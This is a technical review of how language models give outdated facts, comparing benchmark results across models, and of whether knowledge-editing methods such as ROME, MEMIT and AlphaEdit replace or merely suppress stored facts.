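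Models answered in their own words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was current, outdated or otherwise wrong. The share of all questions that received outdated answers ranged from 23.1% for Gemma 3 4B on disease outbreaks to 54.9% for Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS. GPT-5 mini, the newest model in the test, gave current answers to 29.6% of the AWS questions and outdated answers to 42.9%. Gemma's low rate does not indicate up-to-date knowledge, because 53.3% of its outbreak answers were neither current nor outdated.

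Accuracy was usually much lower on changing facts than on stable ones. The largest gap was 31 percentage points, for Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 60.7% on stable facts about disease outbreaks and 29.4% on changing ones. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on changing Azure facts than on stable ones, though it got fewer than one in five right either way. To keep changing facts out of the comparison set, Nakshatri and colleagues removed all documents from the four groups of topics with the most changes. Those topics may also be harder in other respects, so the two sets of questions are not perfectly matched.

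Some answers counted as outdated may still be correct. One question asks how Amazon Kendra gets information about users' access rights, and several methods from different announcements remain valid. A judge with only the latest announcement as its answer key could call a valid older method outdated. But such questions don't explain the poor results, because accuracy fell further, by up to 9 points, when the researchers kept only questions on which the new answer made the old one false.

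When a model had given an outdated answer in its own words, it still picked the current answer from a list 45% of the time for AWS, 41% for Azure and 32% for disease outbreaks. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had often learned the current fact but failed to produce it without a cue, though some of the correct picks must have been lucky guesses. Putting the current date in the prompt generally didn't help, but spelling out the exact topic of the question raised accuracy by up to 11 points.

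### Results for newer models

Most of these results come from models that their developers have since replaced. Law offers some more recent evidence, but few legal tests can provide an outdated-answer rate. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 53 legal tests from 19 jurisdictions and found none that graded which version of the law an answer relied on. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on changing Bangladeshi customs rules. The best average score in any setting, with or without documents, was 68.5%, but this score doesn't show how many of the errors were old rules.

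Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, separated old answers from other errors. He took 916 figures from Norwegian law, such as tax rates, benefit amounts and age limits, and asked models for the value in force on a stated date. A program compared each answer with the dated history of the rule, so the scoring did not depend on a judge model. He excluded items with errors or other problems and reported results for the remaining 880.

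Claude Opus 5.5, whose training data end on June 30, 2026, answered 46.7% of the test questions correctly, and 6.5% of its answers were outdated, compared with 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may be improving, but the confidence intervals overlap (4.0% to 9.3% for Opus 5.5 and 8.0% to 14.5% for Opus 4.6), and Nicolaysen tested the two models in separate runs. The older Sonnet 4.6 also had an outdated-answer rate of 6.5%.

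The figure for Opus 5.5 understates how often the model gave an old answer after a rule had changed. In 219 of the 880 questions, the value was the same in the previous period, so a model that recalled the previous period's value would still be correct. Among the 566 questions where the value had changed and the new one took effect before the model's training data ended, 9.2% of its answers were outdated. The median age of these outdated answers was one year.

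Far more of its errors were numbers that had never applied in the recorded history. A model that guesses a number can also match an old value by accident, which complicates comparisons between groups of questions. Nicolaysen pooled five models and found that their outdated-answer rate was 17.8 points higher for values that took effect after their training data ended than for earlier values. But the newer values had longer histories, so a wrong guess had more old values to match. When he counted only the most recent different value as outdated, the difference shrank to 3.9 points, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7, and he does not consider the original result robust.

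*Outdated numeric values from Norwegian statutes and regulations in a further-trained model* (Nicolaysen, 2026) is a follow-up that used 503 of the same questions to compare Google's Gemma 4 26B with Borealis 2, a version of Gemma that the National Library of Norway had trained further. Both models gave outdated values in 5.6% of the answers that the program could interpret. The rate is low mostly because both models had learned little about these rules. Borealis 2 gave 25 outdated values and only 14 correct ones, while Gemma 4 gave 26 outdated and 23 correct. The library changed several things in its further training, so the comparison can't show the effect of training on newer text alone.

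### Why the rates differ so much

The table lists results from the three studies that counted both current and outdated answers from memory. The last column leaves out refusals and other errors, so it shows what share of the remaining answers was outdated.

| Model | Questions | Current | Outdated | Outdated share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Norwegian law (Nicolaysen) | 46.7% | 6.5% | 12% |
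| Claude Opus 4.6 | Norwegian law | 43.9% | 11.2% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Norwegian law | 11.7% | 5.5% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | Medical guidelines (Guan and colleagues) | 70.7% | 15.1% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical guidelines | 54.9% | 25.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | Disease outbreaks (Nakshatri and colleagues) | 50.6% | 30.8% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | AWS announcements | 29.6% | 42.9% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWS announcements | 14.4% | 42.9% | 75% |

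Gemma 4 31B has the lowest outdated-answer rate in the table, but this is because it was wrong in some other way on most questions. It gave about two correct answers for every outdated one. Opus 5.5 has the next lowest rate because it was correct more often, with seven correct answers for every outdated one.

Llama 3.1 8B, tested in two of the studies, had an outdated share of 32% on medical guidelines and 75% on AWS announcements, so the questions can matter as much as the model. The medical test offered a list of options and named the year of the guideline, while the AWS test did neither. AWS also changes the details of its services often, and few people besides its customers write about them. The legal and medical questions both stated a date, which a user asking who runs Apple normally would not. No single rate from the table can therefore predict how often a current model will give its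 users old answers.

### What an old answer can mean

Suppose a model's training data end in late September 2026, a few weeks after Ternus took over, and it still gives Cook as Apple's CEO. Its training data may not have included any report of the change. They may have included some reports, but too few for the model to learn the new fact among fifteen years of articles about Cook. Or the model may have learned that Ternus took over but still assign Cook a higher probability. In each case, the answer would count once toward the outdated-answer rate.

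Most developers state when a model's training data end but don't publish the data, so it is usually impossible to look up which explanation is right. Nakshatri and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 8B indirectly, using a method that guesses from the model's probabilities whether a document was in its training data. The method flagged 77% of the AWS documents from before the stated end date and 50% of the later ones. For Azure, it flagged 81% and 71%. If the stated end date is right, none of the later documents were in the training data, so the method was wrong about most of the later Azure documents. At best, the check shows that the earlier documents were more familiar to the model on average, but it can't show whether the training data included the announcement of a particular change.

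Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date the training data ended. If missing text were the main cause, accuracy would drop sharply for facts that changed after that date. On the questions that Vladika and colleagues took from Cochrane reviews, average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year, although the models' training data extended into 2023. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* tested models on 18 recurring events, such as the most recent Summer Olympics.

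 According to that 2026 study, no model's answers pointed to one consistent year. A model's knowledge therefore doesn't stop at a single date.

This is probably because people have had less time to write about recent changes. Unlike the other models, OLMo 2 has public training data, which Vladika and colleagues searched for the Cochrane reviews. They found all of them, and the titles of older reviews appeared more often than those of newer ones. So missing text probably doesn't explain this model's outdated answers. But the counts are averages by year, so they don't show that OLMo 2 gave the old verdict on the particular questions where older reviews were more common.

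That doesn't show whether a model failed to learn a rarely mentioned change or learned it and still favors the old answer. To find out, researchers have to check whether the model can produce the newer answer at all, as Hossain and colleagues do by adding a date to the question.

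## The view that an edit replaces the stored fact

The replacement view assumes that a model stores each fact at a particular place in its weights, where an edit can overwrite it. Meng and colleagues designed ROME partly to test their understanding of how a model stores facts. They started from an older account of what the MLP layers do.

### MLP layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that an MLP layer works much like a lookup table that allows partial matches. Apart from a constant term, its output for an input vector x is

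FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a *key* and vᵢ is its *value*. The layer scores how well x matches each key, f sets negative scores to zero, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by the resulting scores.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that best matched each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to military text ending in "base" or "bases". The researchers also turned each value into a prediction of the next word. In the upper layers, this prediction agreed with the next word of the key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower layers, the agreement was close to zero.

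These results don't mean that each fact has its own key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. Meng and colleagues therefore treat the layer's whole pattern of scores as one key, and the vector that the layer's second matrix returns for it as one value. A single matrix can then hold many overlapping associations.

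### Tracing a fact to its layers

To find the layers that matter for a fact, Meng and colleagues developed *causal tracing*, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal vector for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which subject the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
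3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish its calculation. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that vector carried information about the answer.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the information passes. The researchers did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the vector for the subject's last token at layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there.

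The vector at layer 15 contains contributions from both attention and MLPs. To separate them, the researchers restored each one alone at the subject's last token. Restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6. They restored ten neighboring layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, which suggests the model assembles a fact over several layers.

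Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers take in the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention later copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an editor could choose one layer and write the new fact there.

### How ROME rewrites an association

ROME changes W, the second matrix of one MLP layer. It first computes a key k\* for the subject by placing the subject after 50 short random texts, running the model on each, and averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token.

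The value v\* has to make the model give the new answer. An optimizer searches for a vector that makes "Paris" probable when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

It remains to find a new matrix that returns v\* for k\* and otherwise changes as little as possible. Write the keys already in the memory as the columns of a matrix K and their values as the columns of V. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit to them, the matrix that minimizes ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

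WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should minimize the same error but must also satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers for this condition, the equation becomes

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The change is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix and gives the method its name. The numerator of Λ is the value the layer should return minus the value it returns now. C⁻¹ turns the change away from directions that the other keys use heavily. Nobody can list all the keys and values in a trained model, but the formula needs only C, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text.

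### A two-dimensional example

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. In a value, the first number supports Seattle and the second supports Paris. The memory holds two landmarks, both in Seattle:

| Landmark | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Pike Place Market | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The matrix W = [1 0; 0 0], with a semicolon between rows, returns the right value for both. The edit should move the Space Needle to Paris, so k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1).

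The two keys give C = [2 1; 1 1], whose inverse is [1 −1; −1 2], so C⁻¹k\* = (1, −1). The product of this vector with k\* is 1, which leaves Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The edited matrix is

Ŵ = [1 0; 0 0] + [−1 1; 1 −1] = [0 1; 1 −1]

The edited matrix returns (0, 1), which is Paris, for the Space Needle and still returns (1, 0), which is Seattle, for Pike Place Market. If the update had used k\* itself in place of C⁻¹k\*, the edited matrix would have been [0 0; 1 0], and it would have returned Paris for the market too.

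The result is this clean only because the memory holds no more keys than there are numbers in each key. With a third key, (0, 1), whose value is (0, 0), the same formula returns (0.5, 0.5) for Pike Place Market, a tie between the two cities. Real matrices hold far more associations than there are numbers in each key, so some disturbance is unavoidable.

In this method, an edit replaces the old value by canceling it. In the example, the edited layer's output for the Space Needle is the old value (1, 0) plus a correction of (−1, 1), which gives (0, 1). This output contains none of the old value for Seattle. The model keeps only the sum of the original and correction matrices, and nothing in that sum marks which part was there before.

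### Editing thousands of facts

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to replace obsolete facts in bulk. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, both methods try to preserve old associations while adding new ones, but ROME insists on an exact match for the new fact and MEMIT accepts a small error. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts and R the differences between their desired and current values, MEMIT's change to one layer is

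Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C also includes a weight that sets how strongly to protect the old associations. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It is designed to close one-sixth of the difference at layer 3, one-fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect old associations in a stricter way. They collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and multiply the change by a projection P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The edited matrix then returns the same values for those keys as before:

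(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the example with two landmarks, the only changes that don't affect Pike Place Market have rows that are multiples of (1, −1), the direction ROME computed. In a real model, the protected keys have some component in almost every direction, so AlphaEdit limits its changes to directions where those components are very small.

### Test results

If an edit replaces a fact, the model should give the new answer to the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and its answers about similar subjects should stay the same. The table shows how often this happened on CounterFact, the set of invented changes. The first two results columns give the share of cases in which the new answer was more probable than the old one. The next column gives the share of questions about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, for which the true answer was still more probable than the edit's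 new answer. The last column gives that same share before editing.

| Method and model | Edits | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Similar subjects, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% | 78.1% |
| ROME, GPT-J (6B) | 1 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% | 83.0% |
| ROME, GPT-J (6B) | 10,000 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 83.5% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J (6B) | 10,000 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 83.5% |
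| MEMIT, GPT-NeoX (20B) | 10,000 | 97.2% | 82.2% | 70.8% | 81.6% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 (8B) | 2,000 | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 89.5% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 (8B) | 2,000 | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 89.5% |

The first two rows come from the ROME study, the next three from the MEMIT study, and the last two from Fang and colleagues. The results in the early rows strongly supported this view in 2022. When Meng and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train one layer of GPT-J on the new fact, the model favored the new answer over the old one on every edited prompt, but the score for similar subjects fell to 10.3% because the model now gave the new answer for almost everything. ROME changed the chosen fact and left most facts about similar subjects unchanged.

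After ROME edited GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by a wide margin, averaging 97.9 percentage points for the edited prompt and 62.7 for paraphrases. The change also appeared in free text. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, kept him in the same field as before.

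MEMIT also did well with true statements. In a test of 10,000 real facts on GPT-J, the MEMIT study found that the desired answer was the most probable one for 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of the paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0% to 26.6%.

These models are now several generations old, and the results for Llama 3 are weaker. MEMIT succeeded on only about two-thirds of the prompts, compared with 98.6% on GPT-J under the same procedure, so the difference seems to come from the model rather than the number of edits. AlphaEdit restored the success rate, but the score for similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. Xie and colleagues report better results for single edits. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all succeeded on 100% of the edited prompts in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, although the study kept only cases in which an edit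 had first appeared to work.

### What should happen to the old answer

If an edit replaces the stored association, the old answer should have no source left. Changing the prompt or other weights might still confuse a model that now names Ternus, but its mistakes should not so often be "Cook". Two findings count against this prediction. Xie and colleagues found that old answers return when the prompt changes, and Holmov and colleagues brought them back by masking a small part of the edited weights.

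Defenders of replacement can explain some of these failures by pointing out that the edits work in only one direction. According to the MEMIT study, "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits, because ROME and MEMIT look up a fact by its subject. An edit to Apple's key doesn't change whatever the model has stored under Cook's, so a prompt that mentions Cook could still produce the old answer even if the edit to Apple worked perfectly.

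A prompt can also change the key. In the two-dimensional example, an unusual introduction might shift the Space Needle's key from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). The original matrix would still have returned Seattle, but the edited one returns (0.5, 0.5), a tie. The model could then give the old answer again, even though the edit is exact for the key it was computed for. On this account the edit did replace the fact, but for too few keys. That is a much weaker claim than most people would take "replaced" to mean, and it doesn't explain why a mask that contains no information about a particular fact can restore it.

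### Where tracing points and where editing works

An edit can overwrite an old fact only if it changes the weights that hold that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing finds those weights. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each with ROME at nine different layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored and editing works by rewriting it there, edits should work best at the layers that tracing identifies.

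Stronger tracing results did not predict more successful edits. Each edit was scored by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing result was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

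The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also used paraphrases, other editing methods, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing result never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance, even when success varied more.

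The high scores are a problem for the view that an edit replaces the stored fact. Tracing located many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits within that range still worked. An edit at layer 6 does not change the weights of layer 17, so if layer 17 held the old fact before the edit, it still holds it afterward.

One possible reply is the ROME study's conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, which would explain why an edit can succeed at so many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But this supports the usefulness of editing while undermining the view that an edit replaces the stored fact. If the model can hold the new fact at layer 6 and the old one at layer 17, writing the new fact doesn't erase the old one. A defender could answer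 that the edit changes what layer 17 receives, so that layer no longer looks up the old fact. That may well happen, but the old fact would then be inaccessible rather than replaced. This answer also can't explain edits that succeed at layers after the one that holds the fact.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an edit can work at a layer that never held the fact. One direction in a layer's activity may distinguish the Space Needle from other subjects but have no effect on later layers. Another may be able to change the answer but normally have the same value for every subject. An intervention that combines the two can use the first to recognize the subject and the second to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues show that such an intervention is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit. ROME could therefore succeed through a pathway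 the model did not use before, though this doesn't establish that most ROME edits work this way.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reach a similar conclusion about edits to a model's internal activity. When they computed the best possible edit for each location, edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that its location originally held the behavior, which weakens the case for using ROME's high scores to infer where facts are stored.

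Newer studies mostly agree that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at one fixed layer. With a variant of ROME on Gemma 3 12B, the fixed layer scored 85.4% on a set of biographical facts, against 93.0% for the best layer per fact and 68.2% for the layer chosen by tracing. On CounterFact, the fixed layer did as well as the best layer per fact. If every fact had its own location and had to be edited there, one layer should not work so well for all of them.

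Tracing may not give a stable location. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. These are only a few examples, but a method that edits one layer needs a more consistent location.

Some results give tracing more support. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, tracing and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another, Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), layers chosen by tracing did slightly better on the edited facts than the last three layers (95.2% against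 94.8%), but the last three layers are a weak baseline.

Tracing has been more reliable for identifying which token matters. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped reveal the role of the subject's last token, and ROME works better when applied there than at other tokens. They argue that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, which is not necessarily where an edit can change the answer.

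Some newer editors leave the original weights unchanged. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) still treats MLP layers as memories, but it stores all edits in a new matrix alongside the original. The new matrix starts at zero, and the model uses it only when a prompt resembles an edited one. The layer's output is the original value plus whatever the new matrix adds, so the old fact remains in the model by design. Synthetic document finetuning, which can change weights in every layer, is a better candidate for replacing the stored fact than an edit to one layer or a few.

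## The view that an edit suppresses the old fact and leaves it in place

ROME rewrites a single matrix, although a model can apparently reach the same fact by several routes. The suppression view of Holmov and colleagues could explain how such an edit still changes the model's answer, because an edit that outweighs the old answer doesn't have to change the fact on every route.

If all edits suppress old answers in the same way, edits to unrelated facts should depend on many of the same weights. Removing those weights should then bring back many old answers at once, including answers about facts that the researchers did not use to find the weights.

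### One mask for thousands of edits

To look for these weights, Holmov and colleagues trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. The model multiplies each edited weight by the matching entry, so a one keeps the weight and a zero removes it. If an edit changed a weight from 0.5 to 0.7, a zero in the mask sets it to 0 rather than restoring it to 0.5. The mask therefore removes part of the original matrix along with part of the edit.

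For ROME, they took 3,000 invented changes from CounterFact, covering ten relations, and made each edit separately, which gave them 3,000 edited matrices. For each training example, they put the matching edited matrix into the model, applied the shared mask, and asked about the edited fact. Training adjusted only the mask and left all the weights fixed. It had to satisfy three constraints:

- The old answer must be clearly more probable than the new one. The margin has to be −3 or lower, which makes the old answer at least 20 times as probable.
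- The mask should remove no more than 10% of the weights.
- The model's output probabilities should stay close to those of the unedited model.

If s is the share of weights removed and KL measures how far the output probabilities are from the unedited model's, the quantity that training minimizes is

L = β·KL + max(0, s − 0.10) + max(0, margin + 3)

β sets the weight of the KL term. The other two terms are zero while their constraints hold. Mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. The researchers rounded them to 0 or 1 afterward, using a different cutoff for each model, so a finished mask can exceed the 10% limit.

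In GPT-2 XL, such a mask has about 10 million entries and could fit 3,000 training edits without capturing anything they share, so the important test was on 1,700 edits to other facts from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on only the last edited layer, and tested it on a separate batch of 1,000 edits.

| Method and model | Weights removed | Old answer ahead, training edits | Old answer ahead, held-out edits | Same top prediction as unedited model, held-out edits |
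|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The masks worked nearly as well on held-out edits as on training edits in GPT-2 XL, and less well in the two newer models. For MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, the 4.5% of one layer's weights is only 0.9% of all the weights MEMIT had edited. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations absent from training, putting the old answer ahead in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

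To check for damage, the researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. ROME edits had raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask reduced it to 25.7. But in Llama 3.2, MEMIT edits had raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further, to 12.5. The mask evidently does some damage itself, which is easier to see when the edits did little damage.

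*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, which also recovers old answers by changing only the prompt, repeated the mask experiment with MEMIT and four related methods. On held-out facts, the masks restored the unedited model's top prediction in 62% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and method. Masks trained on one method's edits and applied to the others' restored it in 56% to 79% of cases. All five methods compute their edits from the same keys and values, so this transfer is weaker evidence about editing in general than transfer between five unrelated methods would be.

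### Over-attention as the proposed mechanism

The mask results don't explain how a signal from one layer could override all the layers after it. To find out, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each attention layer and each MLP layer contributed to an answer. They used the logit lens, which converts what each component adds to the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens.

In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55, and the contributions of later attention layers also rose sharply. In Llama 3.2, the edited layer changed little, but attention contributions rose sharply much later, in layers 19 to 21. In both models, MLP contributions after the edited layer followed broadly similar paths for the old and new answers. With the mask in place, the sharp rises in attention contributions disappeared. MEMIT showed the same pattern, but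 each edited layer changed less, and these smaller changes added up in the attention layers.

The researchers conclude that later layers attend too strongly to the edit's amplified signal, and they call this *over-attention*. On this account, the MLPs still process the old fact, but attention carries the new answer to the end of the prompt so strongly that the model doesn't output the old one.

An attention layer's contribution can grow for two reasons, however. Its output for a token is a weighted sum,

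a = Σ αᵢvᵢ

where αᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is the information taken from that token. Suppose a layer puts a weight of 0.2 on the last token of "Space Needle", and the information there supports Paris with a strength of 1. The contribution to Paris is 0.2. If an edit raises the strength to 5, the contribution rises to 1.0 with no increase in attention. The logit lens measures only the contribution, so it can't distinguish over-attention from a stronger signal that receives the usual amount of attention.

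The replacement view also predicts larger attention contributions. Meng and colleagues had already argued that attention copies facts from the subject to the end of the prompt. If an edit replaced Seattle with a strongly encoded Paris, the same attention layers would contribute more to the answer, even if nothing of Seattle remained.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured attention weights and found that some attention heads in edited models focus too much on the edited subject, which they treated as a harmful side effect. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, a model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". On such questions about the subject's other attributes, GPT-J preferred the true answer to the edit's new answer in 79.7% of cases before editing, but in only 11.9%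 after a ROME edit.

To reduce the problem, they added a penalty during editing for any head that put more weight on the subject than any head in the same layer of the unedited model had. The score on other attributes rose from 11.9% to 27.8%. Success fell from 99.9% to 99.8% on the edited prompts and from 99.6% to 96.4% on paraphrases. If edits succeed because of over-attention, limiting it should have made many more of them fail. But the penalty only discourages over-attention, and the score on other attributes was still far below 79.7%, so much of the over-attention may have remained.

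Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, confirm part of the proposed mechanism. They studied ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and updates in the prompt, with about 50 successful and 50 failed cases for each method, all involving facts that the unedited model had answered correctly. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, attention in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer. They could also produce the new answer in GPT-2 XL without changing any weights, by shifting the outputs of attention layers 15 to 40. This worked on 98% of the edited prompts, compared with 3% when they shifted the MLP outputs in the same layers.

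Cao and colleagues found that attention and MLP layers together suppressed the old answer, whereas in Holmov and colleagues' account the later MLPs work much as they did before the edit. The overall pattern was similar when the new fact appeared only in the prompt. New answers may therefore usually reach the output largely through attention, whatever kind of update supplied them.

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether edits could succeed without the weights that the mask removes. When they applied the trained mask while ROME was computing its edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that successful edits need these weights, but that is too strong, since more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The drop also doesn't show that the other edits failed for lack of over-attention, because the mask blocks part of the only matrix ROME can change. A random mask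 that removes equally many weights from the same parts of the matrix would show how much of the drop comes from general damage to the matrix.

### Other ways to reverse an edit in the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, reverse edits without training a mask. Their method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest:

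Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ROME's change is itself a strong rank-one matrix, so it should show up among the first components. The researchers delete the first k components. They don't need to know which fact someone edited or what the original weights were.

They tested this on 310 ROME edits and counted how often the model returned to the next token it had produced before the edit. The best results were 94.5% for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the first component alone reversed 87% of the edits. That component and the edit had a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means they point in the same direction), so deleting it is nearly the same as subtracting the edit.

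The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows why such a reversal doesn't settle whether the old fact was suppressed or replaced. There, the edited matrix [0 1; 1 −1] returns (0, 1) for the Space Needle, which is Paris with no trace of Seattle. Its strongest component is about [−0.45 0.72; 0.72 −1.17], which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the edit. Deleting it leaves

[0.45 0.28; 0.28 0.17]

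For the Space Needle, this matrix returns (0.45, 0.28), so Seattle is ahead again. The old answer came back even though the edit had completely replaced the layer's output. The edited matrix is the sum of the original and the edit, so deleting most of the edit recovers most of the original.

Subtraction can't explain all the results. In Llama 3, the first component had a similarity of only 0.20 with the edit, and reversing the edit required deleting several components. Edits made with AlphaEdit were spread across even more components. Youssef and colleagues had to delete 475 of the 1,600 components in each edited matrix to reverse 81% of these edits in GPT-2 XL, and 2,162 of 4,096 to reverse 64% in Llama 3. If a model returns to its earlier output after losing more than half the components of several matrices, including the strongest ones, that output probably depends mainly on other layers.

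However, the earlier output was often not the old fact. Unedited GPT-2 XL continued the prompt "Concha Espina passed away at" with "the age of 84". The edit changed the continuation to "Melbourne", and reversing the edit changed it to "the age of 87". This counts as a successful reversal because the original and reversed continuations begin with the same token, but it provides no evidence that the model stores where Espina died. The *top-1 overlap* in the mask study has the same weakness.

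Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to reverse some edits and keep others. They also started from the strongest components, but trained *gates*, numbers between 0 and 1 that shrink individual entries in each component's vectors, instead of deleting the components. For the facts whose edits were to be reversed, the gates should make the model answer as it would with those components deleted.

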